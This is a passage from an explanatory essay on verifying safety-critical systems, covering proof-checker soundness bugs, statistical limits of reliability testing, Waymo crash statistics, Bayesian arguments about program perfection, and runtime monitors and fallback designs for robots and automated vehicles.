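In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a problem outside the kernel. Lean lets users run a calculation as compiled code and accept the answer, which is faster than having the kernel check each step. For one function that extracts part of a text, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers in an extreme case. Together they implied that an empty text was not empty, and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction in a few lines. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and the list for this one shows that it relies on compiled code, which would have warned a careful reader.

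Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, had soundness bugs too. In August, Red Hat (2026) recorded one in the check that a definition's calculations always finish. The check could accept a definition that never finishes, which let a user derive a number equal to its own successor. Red Hat recorded another bug the same day. If a user switched off a logical check in one part of a file, the check could stay off in the kernel afterwards, even though Rocq reported that it was on again.

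### How much small kernels and independent checkers help

Developers of proof assistants have an answer to these problems. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* recommends a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to examine completely, and independent versions of it in other languages. seL4's developers think an error in their proof checker is very unlikely to matter, and advise anyone worried to look at the assumptions about hardware and unverified code instead. The critical bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verification tools were also outside the core that reasons about proofs.

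This answer is convincing when the people writing the proof are trying to get it right. An engineer's mistake in the proof about the robot's brakes would go unnoticed only if it coincided with a rare bug in the kernel. If two checkers each accepted one in 10,000 faulty proofs, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in 100 million.

That calculation doesn't apply to someone searching for a proof that both checkers will wrongly accept. Such a person needs only one bug in each, and the Collatz "disproof" showed that this can be done. AI has made the search easier. Brossard quotes Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, as saying, "This is going to keep happening." Separately written checkers can also share a mistake, as the August bug about propositions suggests. Engineers therefore have more reason to worry about a proof from a stranger than about one they wrote themselves.

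Small kernels also tend to grow. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. For Lean 4, developers extended the kernel to improve performance, adding features such as nested inductive types and arithmetic on very large numbers, and these additions brought some soundness bugs. The Collatz bug involved nested inductive types, and another problem in 2026 came from the arithmetic library.

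Carneiro's remedy is a checker written in Lean, which can check all of Lean's mathematical library and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original kernel. Because it is written in Lean, people can also use Lean to prove it correct. By 2024 Carneiro had completed only part of that proof, and had found an error in one of his earlier proofs about Lean's logic. The checker also relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, so it is less independent than one written in another language.

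Repairing a faulty kernel quickly limits the damage, but proofs it has already accepted may still be wrong. Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with the corrected version. This should take little effort for most projects, since a computer does the work and a valid proof will normally pass again. Engineers can therefore keep reducing the risk from faulty proof checkers.

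### What a perfect trusted base would leave

If engineers removed every error from the trusted base, they could be sure that the running program satisfies S. But, as with further refinement, they would have no new reason to believe E, and the robot would still hit the trolley on the mopped floor.

How much errors in the trusted base matter depends on the system. For a compression library, they may account for much of the remaining risk, because the specification is close to what users want and the environment consists mostly of other software. For the robot, suppose the chance of a collision in a given year is 1 in 10,000 from errors in the trusted base and 1 in 50 from slippery floors. A perfect trusted base would reduce the total from about 2.01 per cent to 2 per cent.

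Hardware belongs partly to both problems. A processor is a physical object, and as seL4's developers point out, a cosmic ray can change what is stored in memory, and no proof can prevent that. But manufacturers make many copies of each processor design, so what engineers learn from one copy helps with the others. Lean's developers could likewise correct their kernel for everyone with a single release, but each hospital has to measure the grip of its own floors.

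## How much testing can show about rare and new events

Suppose the hospital's engineers run the delivery robot for 1,000 hours and it never hits anything. The test used the real floors, sensors and brakes, so it covered facts that the proof had to assume. But a robot that hits something once every 2,000 hours on average would still have about a 61 per cent chance of completing the same test without a collision.

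### The rule of three

Let λ be the average number of collisions per hour. If λ stays the same and each hour is independent of the others, the chance of *n* hours without a collision is

e^(−λ*n*)

Engineers can then ask how high λ could be before such a clean result became surprising. They usually choose the rate at which the robot would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives λ*n* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

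λ ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 hours without a collision, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the robot averages fewer than 3 collisions per 1,000 hours. This means that a robot with a higher rate would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of colliding during the test. The probability that this robot's rate is below the bound may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

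Making the bound ten times lower requires ten times as much testing. A single collision during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

### One failure in a billion hours

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that catastrophic failures in civil aircraft occur less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

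By the rule of three, testing one copy of a system to this standard takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini, and two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), give different figures because they ask different questions:

| Calculation | What it gives | Test hours | Years with one copy |
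| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule of three | 95 per cent confidence in a rate below one per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 |
| Littlewood and Strigini | An even chance of another billion hours without failure | 1 billion | 114,000 |
| Butler and Finelli | The average wait for one failure, if a billion 10-hour flights produce one | 10 billion | 1.14 million |

Butler and Finelli's target is ten times stricter per hour than the other two, so demonstrating it by the rule of three would take about 3.4 million years of failure-free testing.

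Running 10,000 copies at once would cut Butler and Finelli's testing time to 114 years, but they say that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Systems that act seldom can be tested faster. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the same test takes 1.32 years with a single copy. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second, so testers cannot speed up its test this way.

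Fixing each fault and extrapolating from the improvement does not help much either. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later fixes tend to remove rarer ones. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from another program and found that 23 faults would have to be removed before it met their target, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

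Aviation authorities responded to this difficulty by certifying software without a failure probability, under guidance that prescribes good development practice. Some engineers defend this by arguing that nobody can measure such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that choosing between practices requires some judgement about which will lead to fewer accidents, and that probability is the natural way to express that judgement. They also reject a fixed limit on what testing can support, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, which other writers had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

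### What driverless cars have shown on the road

Car crashes are common enough for testing to show more about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. At the time of the study, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

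That figure applies only if no one dies during the test. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require a fleet as dangerous as human drivers to cover 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 people would die.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82 per cent reduction. This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. With 185 crashes, chance alone makes the rate uncertain by about 14 per cent either way, far too little to explain the difference. Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse.

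Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's target of 275 million, but they don't settle how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths over that distance, and a count that small can vary a lot by chance. The national rate also covers all kinds of vehicles and roads, whereas Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas. If deaths on comparable city roads are half as frequent, the target doubles to 550 million miles.

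Waymo produced those comparisons itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, has made a separate one. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that IIHS found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports that crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent.

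IIHS had to exercise some judgement, because companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police. Its researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and kept 22 per cent of them. They counted every crash a car was involved in, whoever caused it. The results also varied by place. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives these differences:

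| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 76 per cent lower |
| Los Angeles | 71 per cent lower |
| San Francisco | 35 per cent lower |
| Austin | 4 per cent higher, from a small sample |

A national average would have hidden the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco. IIHS could not make the comparison for other companies because they do not have to publish their mileage.

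Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that average human drivers include distracted people in old cars, so the figures may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This matters when judging whether the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but less to a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, because the robotaxis would replace the drivers it has now. Infobae also reports a warning from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that overall figures can obscure traffic jams and unusual cases. The San Francisco power cut is one example.

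There is now good evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in the places where they drove. The evidence is much weaker for deaths. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles. Drivers at the national rate would cause about 0.09 deaths over that distance, so we could learn almost nothing about the cars' risk of fatal crashes from an absence of deaths there.

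### When past trips are a poor guide

An operational profile lists the situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) represents it as a probability O(*x*) for every possible input *x*. The chance of failure on a random input is then the sum of O(*x*) over the inputs that the system handles wrongly. The same program can therefore have different failure rates in places with different operational profiles.

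Suppose the floor is wet on 1 trip in 1,000, and the robot hits something on a tenth of those trips but on no others. It collides once in 10,000 trips. A new cleaning contractor starts mopping during the day, so the floor is wet on 1 trip in 50. The robot now collides once in 500 trips, although nobody has changed it. Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem with operating systems, whose reliability differed greatly from one site to another. In 1993 they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

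The rule of three also requires independent trials. If 100 robots share a corridor on one dry afternoon, they log 100 hours of driving every hour, but they test only one floor on one afternoon. An oil spill there might make all 100 slide. Similarly, a large fleet of taxis can drive millions of miles without encountering a citywide power cut, and then hundreds of them can encounter one at once.

Finally, the system must stay the same. Strictly speaking, engineers have to start counting again from zero after a software update, because the update might have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nothing limits how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Even if each update has only a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, a company that releases monthly updates has a 45 per cent chance of introducing at least one such fault within five years.

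Engineers can keep some earlier evidence if they can prove that an update leaves the behaviour it covers unchanged. For example, if an update changes only a robot's log messages, the old braking tests may still be valid.

But leaving a system unchanged is also dangerous in an open environment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that systems in open worlds will meet new kinds of object, vehicle or disease even within the conditions they were designed for. It concludes that developers must keep detecting these and retraining the system. So the updates that help a system cope with a changing world also weaken the evidence from its past record. For example, Waymo changed how its cars respond to regional power cuts after December 2025, and its 271 million miles include driving from before and after that change.

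### Estimating the chance of something new

Engineers can estimate how often a system will meet something it has never met before. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose the hospital's engineers keep records of 10,000 trips and sort them by what the robot encountered, such as a mopped floor, a bed across the corridor or a loose balloon. They find 30 kinds of event that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip brings a new kind is

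30/10,000 = 0.3 per cent

Of the 10,000 recorded trips, 30 were of a kind that occurred only once. A trip removed at random would therefore have a 30 in 10,000 chance of being new to someone who had read only the other 9,999 records. If the next trip comes from the same mix of trips, it should be new about as often, so the engineers can expect roughly 3 new kinds of event in the next 1,000 trips. This estimate is uncertain, since another 10,000 trips might easily have produced 20 or 40 kinds that occurred only once.

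The estimate assumes independent trips and a stable operational profile, as the rule of three does. It also depends on how people sort the records. Few events will have occurred only once if they count every wet floor as one kind, but nearly every wet floor will be unique if they distinguish them by exact shape. They cannot count anything that the robot's sensors missed and nobody else wrote down. The 0.3 per cent covers all new events, from a harmless balloon to a gas leak.

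The total chance of a surprise doesn't show how quickly engineers can reduce it. Imagine two hospitals in which the robot meets a surprise once in 1,000 trips, and the engineers deal with each kind after its first appearance:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of surprise at the start | 10 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | 1 trip in 10,000 | 1 trip in 100 million |
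| Kinds left after 100,000 trips | Almost certainly none | About 99,900 |
| Chance of a surprise on the next trip | Close to zero | Still about 1 in 1,000 |

Hospital B has a heavy tail, meaning that events that are each extremely rare add up to a substantial risk. After 100,000 trips, its engineers have made about 100 repairs but barely reduced that risk. By then, the Good–Turing estimate could be used to distinguish the hospitals, because most kinds of surprise at A would have appeared about ten times, while nearly all those recorded at B would have appeared only once.

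Nobody knows in advance how many kinds of rare event a city street can produce. Software itself can also contain many faults that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The harm from surprises can have a heavy tail too. If one surprise in 10,000 starts a fire and the rest only scratch paint, the first 100 surprises will probably include no fires, and the hospital will underestimate the risk if it relies on them alone.

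### What simulation adds

A simulator can run more trips in a night than take place in a hospital in a century. It can also repeat events that would be dangerous to stage, such as a child running out of a doorway. But the simulated trips include only what the simulator's developers put into them.

Suppose the simulator varies the robot's braking rate between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second squared. After a billion simulated trips without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 collisions per billion trips. That bound applies only to the simulated hospital, where braking never falls to 0.5, as it did in the mopped corridor. Running another billion trips would not add a slippery floor. The Good–Turing method fails here too, because after enough trips it puts the chance of finding something new near zero, which is correct only for the simulator.

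Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but that other doubts then become more important, namely whether the test software feeds in realistic situations and correctly recognises a failure.

Simulation is most useful for events that people already know about. If the robot collides in 10 per cent of simulated trips over a wet floor, engineers still need the hospital staff's records to find out how often real trips cross one. If 1 real trip in 1,000 does, they can predict about one collision in 10,000 trips from this cause.

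### Measuring the assumptions of a proof

A proof can reduce the amount that engineers have to learn by testing. If E is the set of assumptions about the environment, then on any trip

P(collision) ≤ P(collision when E is true) + P(E is false)

This approach overstates the risk because it treats every trip on which E is false as a collision. Littlewood and Strigini describe it as a way to make the uncertainty explicit. Proof lowers the first term, but the second has to be measured.

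For the robot, the important assumption is that the brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second. Engineers could measure the braking rate at 3,000 randomly chosen places and times. If every result is high enough, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that grip is too low less than 1 time in 1,000. Collecting the same evidence from ordinary trips would take much longer. If only 1 trip in 50 has an obstacle that forces the robot to use its full stopping distance, testing the grip 3,000 times would take 150,000 trips.

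Braking tests also show how close each floor came to the limit. A result of 2.1 is a warning, even though it counts as a pass. Software tests seldom give such warnings. A program may fail at a single distance while its results for neighbouring distances look normal. So it makes sense to use proof for the program and measurement for the floor, as far as possible.

### What a proof is worth as evidence

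Engineers can't be completely sure of the first term either, since the specification or the trusted base may contain an error that the proof didn't reveal. They can express this doubt as a probability that the program is perfect, meaning it will never fail while E is true. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that proof and good practice support a claim of probable perfection better than they support any particular failure rate.

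Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure before testing that a program is perfect, but have no idea how often it would fail if it weren't. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for drawing conclusions from such limited beliefs. For everything the engineers don't know, it makes the assumption that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

If a faulty program fails often, the test will expose it. If it fails extremely rarely, it will probably get through the next period of use as well. The worst case lies between these, at a rate that lets a faulty program pass the test about 49 per cent of the time. Imagine 1,000 programs that inspire the same confidence:

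1. 900 are perfect and pass the test.
2. Of the 100 faulty ones, about 49 also pass.
3. In a further period as long as the test, about 25 of those 49 fail.

So 25 of the 949 programs that passed will fail, or about 2.6 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no information at all, would put the chance at 50 per cent after the same test. The gap becomes larger over longer periods:

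| Length of use after the test | Chance of failure, starting from no information | Highest chance, starting 90 per cent sure of perfection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same as the test | 50 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| 10 times the test | 91 per cent | 7.3 per cent |
| 1,000 times the test | 99.9 per cent | 9.9 per cent |

The last column never goes above 10 per cent, because a perfect program stays perfect however long it runs. This is the method's main attraction for systems that must work for decades. But most of the long-term confidence comes from the 90 per cent probability that the program is perfect, and the test contributes little to it. Littlewood and Strigini found something similar in 1993. After only 1,000 hours of testing, engineers could justify an even chance of a million hours without failure only if they essentially believed it before the test.

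### A channel that may be perfect

Designers often add a second program, or channel, that can act if the first one fails. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 demands, we can multiply to get one joint failure in 100 million only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so if one programmer's version fails on an input, another's is more likely to fail on it too.

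Littlewood and Rushby found a way round this problem for a pair of unequal channels. Channel A is a complicated program that fails on a known fraction of demands. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, for instance because engineers have proved it correct. For both to fail, A must fail and B must be imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next, so a hard input cannot make it more likely. If engineers know the two probabilities, they can multiply them:

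P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down in an emergency. British guidance in the early 1990s told engineers never to assume that software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Sizewell B's protection system had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. If one channel was assumed to fail once in 10,000 demands, a second channel would need at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect to meet that requirement. A later British reactor design required no more than one failure in a billion demands, so the second channel would need at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being imperfect.

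Those numbers are hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all *n* of its past projects. Starting from no other information, the chance that it fails on the next one is

1/(*n* + 2)

After a method has produced ten fault-free projects, the chance that the next one has a fault is still about 8 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 takes a flawless record on 998 similar projects, and there is no agreed way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) considered how to check judgements that software is fault-free. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that any machine-learning model for a real application could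 even be fault-free, because people find failures in such models so easily.

The two probabilities may also be uncertain for the same reason. If the same engineers wrote both specifications and did not consider wet floors, they were probably too optimistic about both channels.

Suppose the engineers give the delivery robot a second, proved channel that brakes whenever an obstacle is 2 metres away or less. If "perfect" means only that this channel follows its specification, they may reasonably put the chance of imperfection at 1 in 1,000. But if "perfect" means that the robot never hits anything, the chance of imperfection must include the chance that the corridor is ever too slippery for the robot to stop in time, which the engineers have to estimate by studying the floor.

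## Runtime monitors and fallback actions when the environment is only partly visible

Measurements can show how often hospital floors give the delivery robot enough grip, but the robot has to check during the journey whether the floor ahead is wet. A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether a stated property or assumption still holds. If the monitor reports a problem, the system switches to a fallback, a simpler action meant to keep people safe. A delivery robot's fallback is usually to brake and wait for help.

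### From observation to fallback

A monitor repeats four steps, often many times a second:

1. **Observe:** it reads the sensors, for example to get the speed of everyone in view.
2. **Compare:** it checks the readings against a condition, such as that nobody moves faster than the proof assumes.
3. **Decide:** it works out whether the system can carry on.
4. **Switch:** if not, it hands control to the fallback.

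Aniculăesei uses an example to show how much the timing of braking matters. A hospital robot moves at 4 units of distance per time step, and its design assumes that no obstacle moves faster than 2. An obstacle in the next lane speeds up to 3. One step later, an oncoming obstacle in the robot's own lane also speeds up to 3. If the robot brakes at the monitor's first warning, it stops 2 units short of the oncoming obstacle. If it brakes one step later, it is still moving when they meet.

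The robot avoided the collision partly by luck. The obstacle in the next lane posed no danger, but its speed triggered the warning one step early. If only the oncoming obstacle had been present, the monitor would have warned too late, even though it was working perfectly.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers can plan when a system switches to a fallback by using the Simplex architecture, introduced by the computer scientist Lui Sha. An advanced controller, which may be too complicated to verify, normally runs the system. A decision module switches between it and a simpler baseline controller, which serves as the fallback. Engineers verify only the baseline controller and the decision module.

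*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints, and recoverable if the baseline controller can also keep the system safe from then on. If the delivery robot is half a metre from a trolley and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything. But the state is not recoverable, because the robot needs 1 metre to brake.

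The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the state is still recoverable, so engineers commonly add a margin for how much the state can change in one time step. The delivery robot's state is recoverable as long as the invariant in its proof holds, which is that the robot has more room than it needs to brake. The margin is the distance it covers before the brakes act. The invariant and the margin together give the 2-metre rule in the robot's specification. That rule is already a Simplex switch, so engineers could let a neural network choose the robot's route without repeating the proof about braking.

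The switch relies on the same assumptions as the proof, so it does not protect the robot on the mopped floor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also holds only if the verified baseline controller and decision module run correctly in every control cycle. If the operating system crashes either one, the protection is lost.

An aircraft in flight needs a fallback other than stopping. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation so that even the baseline controller need not be verified in advance. The paper proves that, with these checks, neural networks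 can keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. Like any such proof, this one is about a model of the aircraft.

Designers must also decide when the advanced controller may take over again. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) switches back automatically once the system is safe and stable. In other designs, only a person can end an emergency stop, which is more cautious but may leave the machine blocking the way.

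### ModelPlex and the gap between model and machine

A Simplex switch works as intended only if the real machine behaves like the model. ModelPlex, a feature of the theorem prover KeYmaera X, helps check this by deriving monitors from a model that engineers have proved safe. Aniculăesei reports that Mitsch and colleagues used it with their proofs about ground robots. Their monitors check assumptions about obstacles and motion, as well as the robot's choice of next manoeuvre. Another tool, VeriPhy, can turn such monitors into machine code.

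The monitor compares two successive observations and checks whether the model allows the change between them. In the delivery robot's model, braking reduces its speed by at least 0.2 metres per second in a tenth of a second. Suppose the robot starts braking at 2 metres per second and, a tenth of a second later, is still moving at 1.95. The model does not allow this, so the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies.

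The monitor's warning comes too late on the mopped floor. If the trolley is 1 metre away when the brakes first act, it is about 0.8 metres away 0.1 seconds later, and the robot then needs 3.8 metres to stop. Inaccurate sensors delay the warning further. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 metres per second either way, the monitor may need about 0.27 seconds of braking to establish that something is wrong, and by then the robot has covered about half a metre.

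The same monitor could be useful if the robot briefly tested its brakes before entering the corridor, because it would detect poor grip while there was still room to slow down. This works only if the floor at the entrance is as slippery as the floor further in.

### Dependability cages

A dependability cage combines monitors of an automated system with a component that reacts to their warnings. One monitor checks whether the system's behaviour meets its safety requirements, and another checks whether the current situation resembles those that engineers covered during development. Aniculăesei describes her monitors for environment assumptions as dependability cages without the component that reacts.

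*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a cage with such a component, built for a parcel delivery vehicle. The cage included only the first kind of monitor, which checked two requirements: the vehicle must not hit stationary obstacles, and it may drive only while its camera images are valid.

For the first requirement, the software calculates a safe zone around the vehicle from its speed and steering angle. If the laser scanners detect an object in the zone, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. For the second requirement, the software measures how sharp the images are. Only a human safety driver, who may be in a remote control centre, can release the emergency brake. The driver can also choose a slower driving mode with a smaller safe zone, for instance to pass through a narrow street.

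On a test track, the researchers drove the vehicle towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 kilometres per hour. They adjusted the software until the vehicle always stopped at least 1 metre short. They also filtered out stray laser readings, after which the vehicle completed several laps without stopping unnecessarily. The tests show that the mechanism can work at low speed, but they did not include moving obstacles. The software also could not always distinguish readings of the ground from those of objects.

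*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to software that recognises objects. Its monitor compares the results of different recognition programs inside the safe zone. In a car park, the team drove a Volkswagen ID.3 towards a box with a picture of a car on it. The program using the camera classified the picture as a truck, while the one using the laser scanner did not recognise a vehicle. The monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop.

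The full design lets a majority of programs outvote one that disagrees, but the test car had only two. When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the monitor cannot tell which, so stopping was a sensible response. If both programs had missed the box, the monitor would have detected no disagreement.

### What a finite observation can settle

A monitor only ever sees a finite stretch of a system's history, and some properties concern the whole of it. The table shows what a monitor could establish about the delivery robot if it could observe every relevant event:

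| Property | Can the monitor confirm it? | Can the monitor refute it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot never touches an obstacle | No | Yes, at the moment of contact |
| The robot eventually reaches its charger | Yes, on arrival | No |
| The robot keeps returning to its charger for ever | No | No |
| The robot is never away from its charger for more than 10 hours | No | Yes, once 10 hours have passed |

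A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle whether it is true. "The robot keeps returning forever" is not monitorable, because the robot could stop returning after any number of returns, or come back after any absence and keep returning. Engineers can usually solve this problem by adding a deadline, as in the last row.

Being able to monitor a condition does not guarantee a useful warning. A monitor that checks for a collision detects it only at contact, when it is too late to prevent it. It is better to monitor whether the robot still has room to stop, because it runs out of room before it collides.

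Assumptions about probability are also hard to monitor, because a short run of unlikely events does not refute them. Aniculăesei tested monitors for software that estimates a car's speed and assumes that the car's acceleration stays below a limit at least 99 per cent of the time. The monitors calculate the percentage of time so far that the acceleration has stayed below the limit. During one drive with abrupt braking and acceleration, the assumption failed for roughly the first 230 seconds. Such a monitor can show that conditions have been unsuitable for a while, but one dangerous moment may hardly change the percentage.

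### When two situations look the same

So far the monitor could observe whatever it needed. Now suppose the delivery robot's laser scanner detects a gap in a wall. The gap may be an open doorway or may contain a clean glass door, and the readings are the same in both cases because the laser beam passes through the glass.

To act safely, the robot's software needs a list of every situation consistent with what it has observed. An action is safe only if it is safe in all of them:

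| Action | If the doorway is open | If there is a glass door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive through at full speed | Safe | The robot hits the glass |
| Wait in front of the gap | Safe | Safe |

Waiting is the only safe action in the table, but if the robot always waits, it never delivers its parcel. A more sophisticated program would not help, because it would receive the same readings in both cases.

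Engineers could add an ultrasound sensor, which would detect an echo from the glass and let the software remove one of the situations from its list. The software can also use the robot's memory. If a nurse has just walked through the gap, there was no closed door in it at that moment. But the software has to allow for changes since then, so if the door may have slid shut behind the nurse, the glass door goes back on the list. The robot could also approach so slowly that touching the glass would do no harm, which would make moving forward safe in both situations.

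A monitor for a partly visible system needs to be able to report that it doesn't know. Aniculăesei describes monitors by Cimatti and colleagues that combine observations with assumptions about the hidden part of the system. They give one of four verdicts:

- the property is true if the assumptions are;
- the property is false if the assumptions are true;
- the observations contradict the assumptions;
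- the observations do not settle the question.

Suppose the hospital puts a strip of tape at scanner height on every glass door, so the robot's software treats any gap without tape as open. If someone peels the tape off one door, the readings there fit the listed situation "open doorway". The monitor reports a contradiction only when the readings fit nothing on its list, so it misses an unforeseen situation that looks like a listed one.

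### The price of a blind corner

The robot's software can also allow for what is hidden without identifying it. At a corner where the robot can see only 1.2 metres ahead, it has to assume that an obstacle stands just beyond that distance. It must therefore be able to stop within 1.2 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, its highest safe speed *v* satisfies

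0.5*v* + *v*²/4 = 1.2

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives *v*² + 2*v* − 4.8 = 0, so

*v* = √5.8 − 1 ≈ 1.4 metres per second

The robot has to slow from 2 metres per second to 1.4 before it reaches the corner. This covers a stationary obstacle only.

A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second also uses up some of the distance. The robot takes 0.5 + *v*/2 seconds to stop, so the condition becomes

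0.5*v* + *v*²/4 + 1.6(0.5 + *v*/2) = 1.2

The solution is about 0.29 metres per second. For a child running at 3 metres per second, no speed above zero works, because the child covers 1.2 metres in 0.4 seconds and reaches the robot before its brakes act. The engineers can make the robot slow and light enough that this collision is harmless, or ask the hospital to fit a mirror, sensor or barrier at the corner.

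A robot that follows these limits needs no monitor to detect the hidden person, because its speed already allows for someone being there. However, it must pass every blind corner more slowly, even though most will have nobody behind them.

### Three ways monitoring can fail

**The system may not measure the relevant variable.** The delivery robot has no sensor for the grip of the floor ahead, so a monitor cannot check it. A system may also have a sensor that does not work in a particular place. Aniculăesei warns that large reflective surfaces can make it hard to locate or recognise objects. She tested a robot in a hospital ward with very few such surfaces, and its laser scanner and ultrasound sensors were essentially unaffected. The test gives little evidence of how they would perform in a ward with glass partitions.

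**The monitor may warn too late.** On the mopped floor, the robot measured the grip only by braking, and by then it had too little room to stop. A faster monitoring program would hardly have helped. Engineers need an earlier sign of trouble, or the robot needs to move more slowly until it has measured the grip.

**There may be no safe fallback.** Braking harder does not help much on a slippery floor, because braking depends on the same grip as normal driving. A fallback can also interact badly with the rest of the system. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving vehicle that had to turn sharply from low speed while facing a concrete barrier. To protect the steering system, a controller limited how fast the vehicle could steer at low speeds, so the vehicle drifted off its planned path towards the barrier. The safety system then slowed it down, which tightened the steering limit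 and made the turn harder still. The vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of a junction. Each function was simple on its own, and the problem came from an unfortunate choice of parameters.

The wrong fallback action can cause serious harm, as it did in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, and then stopped. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator in November 2023, the software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

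Cruise later commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which was published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the taxi reached 7.7 miles per hour during this manoeuvre. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

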